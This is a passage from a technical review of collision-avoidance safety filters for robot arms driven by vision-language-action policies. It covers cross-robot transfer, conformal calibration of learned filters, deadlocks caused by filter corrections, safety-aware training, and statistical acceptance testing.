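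The Franka is the hardest test of transfer, because its arms have seven joints and the other robots' arms have six. The filter had to output motion for a seventh joint, which it had not done in training. The filter lowered the collision rate from 66.0 to 60.4 percent, or from 165 to 151 episodes in 250. The network can therefore run on an arm with an extra joint, but the improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance.

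Tabbara and colleagues also removed the two main additions to the HoloBrain-0 tokens. In another version, X-VLA-Safe, they used a different VLA's encoder, with one token per arm instead of one per link.

| Version | Training robots | Left-out robots |
|---|---|---|
| CrossSafe | 39.8% / 23.7% | 49.8% / 29.4% |
| Without distance and direction in attention | 45.4% / 23.8% | 53.4% / 30.0% |
| Without the 16 added numbers | 37.1% / 26.0% | 49.7% / 23.3% |
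| Without either | 38.3% / 31.3% | 51.5% / 35.0% |
| X-VLA-Safe | 50.4% / 17.0% | 53.8% / 16.7% |

The researchers conclude that the additions help the filter generalise. The averages support this only weakly, because the version without either addition had similar collision rates and higher success. On left-out robots, collision rates also varied far more among the five models than the averages differed between versions. The Franka results support the conclusion better, because all three reduced versions raised the Franka's collision rate when it was left out, to between 66.4 and 79.2 percent. X-VLA-Safe did worst overall, which suggests that describing each link is useful, although the change of encoder could also explain the result.

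Training on more robots may also help. On new robots, models trained on four robots had a collision rate of 49.8 percent and a success rate of 29.4 percent, compared with 54.4 and 27.0 percent for models trained on one. On the robots they had trained on, the single-robot models collided slightly less often than the four-robot models, at 37.6 percent, but also succeeded less often, at 18.7 percent. The 4.6-point drop in collisions on new robots is again smaller than the variation between models, and five robots is a small sample for detecting a trend.

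Average contact force fell from 180 newtons without the filter to 114 with it on training robots and 103 on left-out ones. These averages count episodes without a collision as zero. Among episodes with a collision, the average was about 280 newtons without the filter. With the filter, it was about 285 newtons on training robots, where collisions became less frequent but not less forceful, and about 207 on left-out robots.

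### What a real installation would add

The nominal controller in these tests was cuRobo, a conventional motion planner, rather than a VLA. cuRobo received no information about the drinks box, so it kept planning paths through it. After every intervention, it planned a new path from wherever the arm had ended up. A VLA may fail in such positions, as π0 did when X-Safe corrected its motions, so task success could fall further. But a VLA sees the obstacle and might sometimes avoid it without the filter's help.

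All the tests were in simulation, and every scene had one stationary obstacle of the same type. CrossSafe's own 7.8 million parameters were trained without data from the held-out robots, but the original training data for HoloBrain-0's encoders may have included them.

The network is also too slow for the control rate in the tests. One check takes 73 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A40, including 60 for the HoloBrain-0 encoders, but the robot needs a command every 40 milliseconds. A simulator can pause until the check finishes, but on a real robot, an elbow moving at 1 m/s would travel about 7 cm in that time.

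CrossSafe has no formal guarantee. X-Safe and EmbodiSteer use a new arm's own model and need no training for it. CrossSafe also needs the arm's model (its URDF file), but training lets it judge a scene from camera images without a geometric model of the obstacle. New robots using CrossSafe still collided in half the episodes, so it is not yet reliable enough to use alone.

### Predicting collisions between two arms

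A learned filter for a narrower problem performed better. In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) trained a network to predict when a robot's two arms, or an arm and a held object, will collide. Its inputs are the poses of both grippers, the VLA's image features and the next 16 actions. It outputs the smallest distance, the time until contact and a collision risk r between 0 and 1.

CoFreeVLA trains its network on 200,000 simulated samples labeled by a geometric collision checker, then adapts it with 350 recorded runs of the real robot, an AgileX machine with two Piper-style arms. At run time, it scores several candidate action sequences and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk, r. It executes the first action at full speed if r is at most 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.85, it multiplies the motion by 1 − r/0.85, so a risk of 0.5 leaves 41 percent of the motion. Above 0.85, it blocks the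 policy and searches for a short motion that lowers the predicted risk. It returns control to the policy only after r has stayed at or below 0.30 for several cycles.

Liu and colleagues tested six policies on five real tasks. On average, the collision rate fell from 0.54 to 0.23 and task success rose from 0.45 to 0.61. Success can rise with this kind of filter because a collision between the arms often ends the task, and moving the arms apart lets the policy try again. In CrossSafe's tests, the robot had to find a way around an obstacle.

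In a separate comparison with the RDT-1B policy, blocking alone reduced the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.42. Adding the recovery motion reduced it to 0.34, and the full system, which also adjusts the policy's actions, reduced it to 0.25. With blocking alone, 31 percent of blocked episodes still finished the task, compared with 82 percent with the full system. Without the gap between its two thresholds, CoFreeVLA blocked 22 percent of control steps instead of 10 percent.

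Liu and colleagues report 30 trials per task and version, but some of their collision rates, such as 0.28 and 0.32, are impossible with 30 trials, since 8, 9 and 10 collisions give 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. The exact figures should therefore be treated with some caution. The filter stopped some valid motions. In one run, the arms had to come close together to remove a pen cap, and an unnecessary recovery made the task fail.

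All the results come from one type of robot, and the filter's inputs make it unlikely to transfer to another. Two different robots can have the same gripper poses and planned actions even when only one is about to collide. The image features might reveal the difference, but the design doesn't ensure that they will. CrossSafe's link tokens address this problem directly. An engineer can also use geometry to calculate the clearance between two arms of known shape, as in the audit, and would need a learned estimate mainly for held objects whose shape or position is uncertain.

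### Putting a bound on the network's errors

Tabbara and colleagues suggest calibrating CrossSafe with conformal prediction, which uses a network's past errors to bound its next one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) had already applied this method to learned HJ filters for a simulated car.

To calibrate a filter, the engineer takes one random state xᵢ from each of n episodes and runs the learned safe policy from there. This gives the value V*(xᵢ) that the policy actually achieves. The score

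sᵢ = max{ 0, V(xᵢ) − V*(xᵢ) }

measures how much the network overestimated safety. The engineer sorts the scores and calls number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the list q. For a new state x from the same source,

Pr[ V*(x) ≥ V(x) − q ] ≥ 1 − α.

The filter then uses V − q in place of V. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 4 cm, the safe policy takes over as soon as the predicted worst clearance is 4 cm or less.

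The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration states and the new state could swap places without changing the probabilities. Calibration can break this condition, because a filter with a larger margin intervenes earlier and leads the robot into different states. In the car simulation, the researchers trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With α = 0.06, the most accurate network needed a correction of 0.87 and the least accurate one 2.37. The car crashed or left the road in 2 percent of 50 trials with the most accurate network and 22 percent with the least accurate, compared with 46 percent without a filter. The larger correction made the filter more cautious, but the researchers think it led to more failures because the safe policy took over in situations it had not trained for.

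A test of whole episodes avoids this problem. The engineer fixes all the settings, runs N new episodes and counts the number k with a collision. Lin and Bansal's condition for such samples is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes from N. If it holds, the true collision rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. For example, 59 episodes without a collision show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent, and one collision raises the number needed to 93. This certifies a good filter but cannot improve a bad one.

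### Why a new robot strains the guarantee

Episodes from four robots are not exchangeable with episodes from a fifth. The Piper's elbow may come close to obstacles in ways that the other arms' elbows do not, so a correction based on those arms can be too small. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the conformal guarantee weakens gradually if the data drift only slightly, but switching to a different robot body can be a large change.

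*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a method for new groups, here robots, that treats them as random draws from one population. Each of K calibration robots gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared among its episodes, and the new robot gets the same weight with an assumed error of infinity. With four calibration robots, the infinite error has a weight of 20 percent, so no finite correction can guarantee more than 80 percent coverage. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 calibration robots that were not used to train the filter, while CrossSafe's study had five robots in total.

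Even then, the guarantee is an average over robots, so it may not hold for a particular one. A filter that always works on 19 robots out of 20 and always fails on the last would satisfy it. Engineers also choose arms for their price or reach rather than at random from a population.

Calibrating on the new robot itself takes less effort. Ordinary conformal prediction can give a 95 percent bound from 19 episodes, using the largest of the 19 errors as the correction. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines a few observations from the new group with data from earlier ones. With 10 episodes on the new robot and 11 on each of five others, the weight on infinity falls to 1/30, which is low enough for a 95 percent bound. This method again assumes that the robots are exchangeable, but 9 more episodes on the new robot, bringing the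 total to 19, would make that assumption unnecessary.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, drop exchangeability and adjust the correction while the robot runs. After each step, their filter checks whether the new value fell below the bound it had predicted. It then updates its error allowance,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

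where errₜ is 1 after a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. Errors reduce the allowance, so the filter becomes more cautious, and correct predictions slowly relax it. Over T steps, the share of errors differs from the target α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT). With a starting value of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T, or 3.8 percentage points in an episode of 450 steps.

In a simulated driving task with camera images, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. With the adaptive threshold and a target of 20 percent, the average fell to 36, and the car reached about as many goals. However, on a new robot the filter adapts only after it has made errors, and it measures those errors against the network's own later estimates. If the network does not detect that an unfamiliar elbow is about to hit a shelf, its safety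 estimates can stay high, and the filter then does not become more cautious.

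## Keeping the task achievable when the filter intervenes

A filter that prevents collisions can also keep the robot from finishing its task. An episode that ends without a collision or a finished task is a safe failure. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, safe failures rose from 5 percent of episodes with π0.5 alone to 22 percent with their filter.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on what the engineer measures. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns objects to target poses. With the filter, the hand precisely reached 67.2 percent of goals, down from 75.6 percent, but it dropped the object only 4 times in 1,200 goals, down from 16. It reached an average of 42.9 out of 50 goals before its first drop, compared with 31.8 without the filter. If a person has to pick up every dropped object, the hand may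 well get more done with the filter.

### How corrections spoil a task

A policy learns from demonstrations which action should follow which camera image. If the filter moves the gripper somewhere it never went in the demonstrations, the next image is unfamiliar and the policy's next action may be useless. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this distribution shift on a Franka arm with an obstacle in its direct path. Adding a filter to π0.5 prevented every collision, but task success fell from 30 to 5 percent on one task and from 45 to 5 percent on another.

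The policy also receives no new image until the arm has executed the current part of the chunk. Until then, targets measured from the start of the chunk keep directing the gripper back towards the obstacle. If each target is instead measured from the previous step, the gripper stays offset by the detour and may close beside the cup.

The filter's correction can also cancel the policy's command, leaving the arm stuck. With one constraint, a CBF filter corrects a command by adding a positive multiple of a, the gradient of h. If the policy commands a motion but the arm stands still (q̇ = 0), the correction must be exactly opposite to the command, so the policy is pushing straight into the constraint. Because the constraint is active, a·q̇ = −αh, so h must be zero. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They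 also show that the stopping points do not depend on α, or on which valid function h describes the same safe region, so raising α will not free the arm. Changing the nominal command, the safe region or the weights in the filter's cost can move the stopping point.

Some stopping points are harmless because the slightest sideways motion frees the arm, but at others the arm returns to the same point after a small displacement. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that even one convex obstacle can create a stopping point to which the arm returns.

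A simple example shows when the filter can trap the gripper before it reaches the goal. The gripper is a point in a horizontal plane, and the policy always commands it straight towards the goal. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the obstacle, so the gripper slides along the edge as long as sliding brings it closer to the goal. If the obstacle is an ellipse with half-width b and half-depth c, and the goal is directly behind it, the middle of the front edge is a trap when the goal is less than b²/c from that point.

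For a round post with a radius of 5 cm, b²/c is 5 cm. Any goal behind the post is more than 10 cm away, which exceeds b²/c, so the gripper slides off the post. For a board with b = 15 cm and c = 4 cm, b²/c is 56 cm, so a gripper reaching for a cup 25 cm away gets stuck in front of the board. Enclosing the board in a circle would prevent this, but the filter would then block any goal close behind the board.

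Reis and colleagues and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) both modify the quadratic program to avoid such points. Both use a control Lyapunov function, which decreases as the robot approaches its goal. A VLA does not provide this function, so these solutions cannot be applied to it directly.

The arm can also move back and forth without making progress. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and that the repeated overrides make the robot "chatter". Mestres and colleagues show that a filtered system can repeat the same loop forever.

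### Finding the cause in the logs

Telling these problems apart requires logging the nominal command, the executed command, h, the time of each policy call and the stage of the task.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The arm clears the obstacle, corrections stop, and the task still fails | Unfamiliar position | Add demonstrations through that position |
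| Corrections repeat in one direction until the next policy call | Outdated chunk | Execute fewer steps per chunk |
| h is near zero and the arm barely moves, but the nominal command is not zero | Deadlock | Plan a route around the obstacle |
| The arm reverses direction again and again, and the episode runs long | Oscillation | Check delays and the update rate, then plan a route |
| Corrections occur far from any real obstacle | Oversized shape or perception error | Correct the obstacle model |
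| The filter often switches to an emergency stop | Conflicting constraints | Find the pair of bodies that causes the conflict |

The intervention rate alone is a poor predictor of task success. On the can task, X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but finished more episodes. With π0 on the Aloha robot, interventions occurred in only 20 percent of steps, yet no episodes succeeded. It is more informative to record how long each series of corrections lasts and whether the robot then proceeds to the next stage of the task.

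A virtual obstacle, which exists only in the filter, helps further separate the causes of failure because it adds nothing to the camera image. If the robot finishes the task with the filter off but fails with the virtual obstacle, the filter's corrections caused the failure. If it fails only when a real obstacle stands in the same place, the appearance of the scene is probably part of the problem, and changing the filter will not help much.

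### Braking, replanning and taking another route

The simplest remedy is to change the motion less. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares two ways of replacing an unsafe action: executing the action that a learned policy rates safest, or sampling for a safe action close to the original one. Sampling gave equal or higher task success in six of eight settings. But it took more than four times the 50 milliseconds allowed per step, so it worked only because the simulator paused until it finished.

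Braking along the nominal path, as PACS does, keeps the arm in familiar positions but cannot get it past a fixed obstacle.

Another option is to discard the rest of the chunk after an intervention and call the policy again with a new image. This solves the problem of outdated chunks but slows the robot down. If a policy call takes 100 milliseconds and the filter intervenes in 4 of 20 steps per second, an arm that waits for every call stands still 40 percent of the time. It may be enough to replan only when the gripper has strayed more than, say, 2 cm from the chunk's path. Replanning does not resolve a deadlock if the same image keeps producing the same command, and it does not make the policy better at handling unfamiliar positions.

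A recovery controller can instead bring the robot back to positions from which the policy is likely to succeed. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) learns these positions from the training data, and *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) tests a similar controller on a Franka arm. Both papers use "safety" to mean the policy's ability to finish its task, so the robot still needs a collision filter.

When an obstacle permanently blocks the way, the robot needs a different route. *LAGO Policy* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to a diffusion policy. Besides the action chunk, the network predicts the gripper's position at the next interaction, such as where it will grasp a cup. It learns these goal positions from 50 demonstrations per task.

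At each cycle, the software moves an imaginary sphere around the gripper along the straight line to the predicted goal. If the sphere hits an obstacle, or the goal is farther away than a set threshold, a planner takes over from the policy. The planner starts with a direct curve and uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find a free path around each part that collides. It then bends the curve towards that path by minimising

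J = λ_s J_smooth + λ_c J_collision + λ_f J_limits,

where the last term penalises motions beyond the robot's physical limits. Near the goal, the policy takes control again for the grasp or placement, from a position that resembles the demonstrations.

Shi and colleagues added unfamiliar obstacles to four tasks on a physical ARX5 arm and ran each method five times per task. The policy alone succeeded in 5 of 20 runs. A local filter, which moved colliding actions to the nearest free position and planned a short detour, succeeded in 10. The full method succeeded in 18. In one failure with the local filter, the arm moved jerkily after an upward correction, the gripper opened unintentionally, and the teapot tipped over.

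Some of this gain may be unrelated to obstacles, because the route planner also replaces long movements that the policy performs imperfectly anyway. Without obstacles and with the planner switched off, the policy succeeded in only 56 of 80 runs on the same four tasks, a lower rate than the full method achieved with obstacles. The paper reports success rates but no collision rates for the comparison.

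LAGO's planner cannot replace a filter, because its collision term is a penalty that the optimiser can trade against smoothness, and it protects only the sphere around the gripper. On another arm, the detour could swing the elbow into a shelf. An engineer could instead give the predicted goal, a gripper position that does not depend on the arm, to a planner that checks every link. Adding the goal output requires retraining, so the method does not suit a policy whose internals are inaccessible.

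### Demonstrating more than one way to finish

Huang and colleagues change the policy's demonstrations rather than the filter. Their method, InteR-VLA, trains the policy on several paths to the same goal, so that after the filter corrects the arm's motion, the arm is more likely to be in a position similar to those in the demonstrations.

They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. Every policy trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations of its task plus 150 more, which differed between versions:

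- direct paths, with obstacles present but not in the way;
- varied paths, such as curves and shifts to the left or right, with no obstacle;
- avoidance paths, which pass above, left or right of an obstacle that blocks the way.

In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The filter followed AEGIS and protected only the gripper. The table gives safe success over 20 episodes per cell.

| Extra demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
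|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

None of the 240 filtered episodes had a collision, so all failures with the filter were safe. The benefit of varied demonstrations is very clear for π0.5. For GR00T it is smaller and, with 20 episodes, more likely to be due to chance. The advantage of avoidance paths over varied ones is also uncertain. This matters in practice because varied paths can be demonstrated without an obstacle and without knowing where one will later be.

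Both kinds of extra demonstrations also gave at least 20 percentage points more safe success than direct ones when the obstacles changed in size, type or location, and this held for each change. With two obstacles, or with an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one, π0.5 reached at least 55 percent, compared with 0 and 5 percent after training on direct paths. Reducing the extra demonstrations from 150 to 50 lowered safe success on the sponge task to 60 and 50 percent for the two versions, compared with 5 percent for direct paths.

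Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of demonstrations rather than their quantity. With the number of demonstrations fixed, safe success rose as the avoidance directions increased from one to two and then three. But the single direction was "above" and the two were "left and right", so the first increase could partly reflect which directions suited the task. In another test, combining 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task gave 65 percent safe success on the drawer, compared with 5 percent for direct demonstrations alone. Engineers may therefore not need to record detours for every task.

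The accompanying proof is less informative than the experiment. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in the direct demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones and p_S the distribution the filtered robot encounters. The distance between two distributions is

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds.

Adding new demonstrations (p_ν) to the direct ones (p₀), in any proportion, brings the dataset closer to the filtered robot's paths (p_S) if p_ν is closer to p_S than p₀ is. Suppose all direct demonstrations pass through the centre, the new ones divide equally between left, centre and right, and the filtered robot goes through the centre 40 percent of the time and right 60 percent. The distance from p₀ to p_S is 1.2, and a dataset with three quarters new demonstrations reduces it to 0.7. The important claim is that the new paths resemble the robot's detours, and the proof assumes this. It also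 treats p_S as fixed, although a retrained policy will move differently and trigger different corrections.

### Training the policy to avoid harm

A policy that proposes fewer unsafe actions gives the filter less to correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train for this with constrained reinforcement learning. A simulated mobile robot searches homes for objects and picks them up. It earns a reward J_r for completing tasks and incurs a cost J_c for violations such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. Training solves

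maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ b.

Both quantities are averages over episodes. A multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost and changes after each round of training:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c − b)}.

λ rises when the average number of violations exceeds the limit b, which gives safety more weight, and falls again once the average is below b. The method permits some violations by design. In the object-finding task, b was 20 percent of the cost that ordinary reinforcement learning had reached, or about 2.3 violations per episode.

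SafeVLA had a lower violation cost per episode than FLaRe, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards only task success. The cost fell from 12.4 to 1.9 when the robot had to find objects, from 7.1 to 0.4 when it had to pick them up, and from 43.4 to 8.1 when it had to do both. Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58 percent reduction, which matches the drop in the total over the three tasks. Success rates rose by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. When the researchers made the tasks practically impossible, the average violation cost was 2.2 with SafeVLA and 71.7 with FLaRe, so the SafeVLA policy caused little damage even when it failed.

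Training with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes raised the cost on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0. Training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps on eight H100 processors.

Newer methods are meant to improve on the adjustable penalty. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns a reachability value from images and trains the policy to recover when it approaches an unsafe state and pursue the task otherwise. It reports 57 percent lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to predict future safety costs during training.

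Training can teach a policy to choose a safe route early and to avoid hazards, such as a hot stove, that a distance constraint does not describe. But nothing then checks each command. Oh and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost still permits rare catastrophes. If each collision adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.02 per episode, a policy that collides once in 50 episodes satisfies it. Hu and colleagues likewise argue for a separate filter, which enforces an explicit boundary at run time. An engineer can also test, correct or replace a filter without retraining the policy.

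### Combining trained safety with a filter

InteR-VLA's results suggest that neither the policy nor the filter is sufficient alone. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from the π0.5 sponge policies, those trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80 percent of episodes, and those trained on avoidance demonstrations did so in 65 percent. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 percent. With the filter, all four figures were 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect real robots to need external protection such as filters or physical barriers.

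Simply adding a filter can hurt performance even when the policy has had safety training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested this with four-legged robots that try to reach a touchdown line while an opponent blocks them. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. One of their baselines uses an adjustable penalty like SafeVLA's. Each cell gives the win rate, then the share of games without a safety violation.

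| Policy | Attack-and-defence game | Symmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable penalty | 63.0% / 67.6% | 37.2% / 69.1% |
| Same policy, filter added afterwards | 49.5% / 75.7% | 44.6% / 91.5% |
| Trained with the filter active | 77.5% / 87.9% | 76.5% / 90.0% |

In the attack-and-defence game, the added filter reduced the win rate of three of the four baselines. Policies trained with the filter active won most often in both games. Their training included the filter's corrections, so they could learn tactics that worked with those corrections.

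Oh and colleagues explain why training with a safety filter need not reduce performance. A perfect filter blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and changes nothing else. Any safe policy behaves the same with or without this filter, so the best safe policy is still available during training. Every other policy becomes safe when filtered, so none can do better than the best safe policy. Reinforcement learning that finds the best filtered policy has therefore found the best safe one.

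Real filters have margins, perception errors and incomplete robot models, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly. If a filter blocks a gap the arm could pass through safely, it rules out some good policies that training cannot recover. The theorem also concerns reinforcement learning, while most VLAs learn from demonstrations. For these VLAs, InteR-VLA's varied paths are a more practical way to prepare for corrections.

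### Moving to another robot arm

None of these experiments tests whether trained avoidance works on another robot body. Zhang and colleagues changed the lighting, colours and materials, but not the robot. Huang and colleagues used one Franka arm, and Shi and colleagues ran their obstacle tests on one ARX5. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' faucet task, where obstacle demonstrations with a floating gripper raised average success across different arms by only 2.4 percentage points.

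A policy can reuse a gripper detour on a new arm because the detour is a path in space, but it cannot account for the new arm's elbow clearance unless it also receives information about that arm. In the audit example, Arm A could draw its wrist back without touching the disc, but Arm B's elbow hit the disc during the same motion. A policy trained with Arm A's filter might never be corrected on this path. On Arm B, a correct filter would stop the motion before contact every time, and the policy might have learned no other way to finish the task. The engineer therefore has to rebuild the filter from Arm B's URDF file, run the tasks again and record new demonstrations where Arm B gets stuck.

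## Testing the filter and judging whether it is adequate

A filter rebuilt for Arm B has new link shapes, new Jacobians and perhaps new margins, so Arm A's test results are weak evidence that it works. Before the robot goes into service, the engineer needs an acceptance test with conditions, trials and pass marks written down in advance. Otherwise, the engineer could decide what counts as a collision after seeing the results and make almost any filter pass.

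### Fixing what the test covers

A result holds only for the installation that the engineer tested, so the test record begins with its limits:

- the arm, its base position, URDF file, controller settings and software versions;
- the gripper, cameras, brackets and cables on it;
- the largest and heaviest objects it may carry;
- the obstacles it may meet, their smallest size and highest speed, and whether people can reach in;
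- the contacts that the task requires.

These limits determine the test conditions. If the robot may carry a 1 kg bottle, the stopping tests need to be run while it carries one. The pass mark depends on the harm a collision could do. Knocking over one plastic cup in 100 episodes may be acceptable, but hitting a person's hand at the same rate is not.

### Testing the model and the filter without the policy

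To test the filter's geometry, the engineer parks the arm beside a block of known size in a few dozen configurations and measures the gap each time. If the filter computes 42 mm and the measured gap is 35 mm, the model overestimates the clearance by 7 mm. The margin has to cover the largest overestimate plus errors from other sources, because all the errors can point the same way. With errors of 7 mm in the arm's shape, 25 mm in the obstacle's position and 5 mm in the controller's tracking, the margin has to be at least 37 mm. Every link, the cables and the held object should each come near the block in at least one configuration. To check the test itself, the engineer can delete a bracket from the URDF file and see whether the measurements reveal the omission.

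Next, a script sends the filter worse commands than the policy is likely to send. These commands drive each link at top speed towards a virtual obstacle, from several directions, with and without a payload. The engineer then adds faults one at a time.

| Fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Obstacle estimate shifted by the largest permitted error | No contact |
| Images delayed by the longest permitted time | No contact at top speed |
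| Camera image frozen | The arm stops within a set time |
| Filter program shut down | The arm stops because commands no longer arrive |
| Constraints that conflict | The fallback runs, and the log records it |

The test has to shift the hazard's estimated position away from the arm, because a shift in a random direction often makes the filter more cautious and hides the problem. Agarwal and Raghunathan displaced the hazard by varying amounts and showed how quickly such errors can remove a filter's benefit.

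### From a sensor reading to a stationary arm

When a person reaches towards the arm, the arm keeps moving until the sensors, the filter and the motors have all responded. The update rates that Wilkinson and colleagues report for VLPSA on hardware give a rough estimate of this delay. In the worst case, new information just misses the update at every stage and waits a full cycle for the next one.

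| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Next LiDAR scan, at 20 per second | 50 ms |
| Next update of the map and safety function, at 40 per second | 25 ms |
| Computing the safety function | 9 ms |
| Next filter step, at 150 per second | 7 ms |
| Robot controller begins to brake (assumed) | 10 ms |
| Total | about 100 ms |

The computing time is an average from a separate timing test, and the last delay differs between robots, so an engineer has to measure both.

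Let v be the arm's speed, u the speed of the hand, T the total delay, a the arm's deceleration and e the measurement error. For the arm to stop before contact, the gap has to be at least

S = (v + u)T + v²/(2a) + uv/a + e.

The first term is the distance the arm and the hand cover during the delay. The next two are the arm's braking distance and the distance the hand moves while the arm brakes. In the PACS example, with the arm at 0.5 m/s, the hand at 1 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and an error of 1 cm, the gap is 13.5 cm without delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 15 cm, bringing the gap to 28.5 cm. Halving the arm's speed reduces this to 19 cm.

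The filter must not have to wait for the policy. On a laptop, Agarwal and Raghunathan measured 177 ms for a typical policy call, while their five-ellipsoid filter finished within 2.2 ms in 99 percent of steps. If one program runs the policy and the filter in turn, and the arm keeps its last velocity during the policy call, the call adds 27 cm to the gap, bringing it to 55 cm. The filter therefore needs its own process, with computing time reserved for it.

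The engineer can measure the delay by adding a virtual obstacle at a recorded time and using the joint sensors to find when the arm starts to slow and when it stops. This test leaves out the cameras, so some runs need a real target moving on a rail. The arm usually takes longest to stop when it is fully stretched and carrying its heaviest payload. The engineer should base the delay budget on the longest delay in many runs, because an average hides the slow steps in which a collision is most likely.

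### Running the same episode with and without the filter

Once these tests pass, the policy takes control. The engineer runs each episode twice, once with the filter and once without it, from the same starting positions and with the same random numbers in the policy. On hardware, foam copies of the obstacles make the unfiltered runs less destructive. Suppose 60 pairs give these counts:

| | No collision with filter | Collision with filter |
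|---|---|---|
| No collision without filter | 38 | 1 |
| Collision without filter | 17 | 4 |

The collision rate falls from 35 to 8 percent. The table also shows that the filter prevented 17 of 21 collisions and may have caused one, perhaps by pushing the elbow into a shelf. The engineer should replay that episode first.

Only the 18 pairs with different outcomes are evidence about the filter's effect. If the filter made no difference, the collision in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur with or without it. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 would then be 2(1 + 18)/2¹⁸, or about 0.00015. The same calculation works for safe success, which has to be part of the pass mark because a filter that never lets the arm move has no collisions.

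The unfiltered runs also show how often the filter was needed. If the robot has no collisions in 100 episodes with the filter, but would have collided in only 20 of them without it, then only about 20 episodes tested the filter's ability to prevent a collision.

Episodes in the same scene tend to have similar outcomes. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore average the differences within each scene and treat the scene averages as their samples. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. With m episodes per scene and a correlation of ρ between them, n episodes are worth about

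n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,600 episodes in 32 scenes and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 270. It is therefore better to test a few episodes in many scenes than many episodes in a few.

The log should also record every time a person helps the robot. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer human interventions can lower costs, but withholding needed help can make the robot less safe. A run doesn't count as collision-free if the operator pressed the stop button just before contact.

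### What a small number of trials can show

Lin and Bansal's condition becomes simpler when a robot has no collisions in n independent episodes. The highest collision rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the value of p at which a run of n clean episodes would have a 5 percent chance.

| Episodes, all without a collision | Highest compatible rate |
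|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the collision rate after n trials without a collision is about 3/n. At that confidence level, 25 collision-free trials cannot rule out a collision rate of 11.3 percent, which would mean about 56 collisions a day for a robot that performs 500 tasks a day.

The same caution applies to the hardware results in earlier sections. In Huang and colleagues' tests, each policy ran 20 filtered episodes per task without a collision, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent for each pairing of policy and task. Combining all 240 filtered episodes lowers the bound to 1.2 percent, but only for that mixture of policies and tasks. Agarwal and Raghunathan's physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes, which gives a 95 percent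 interval of 4 to 46 percent for the true rate.

The count of collision-free episodes has to restart whenever the engineer changes the filter. If the arm hits a box in episode 40 and the engineer enlarges the margin, the 39 earlier episodes no longer count because they tested a different filter. The new test also has to include new scenes, because the larger margin might suit only the old ones.

### What the simulated benchmarks test

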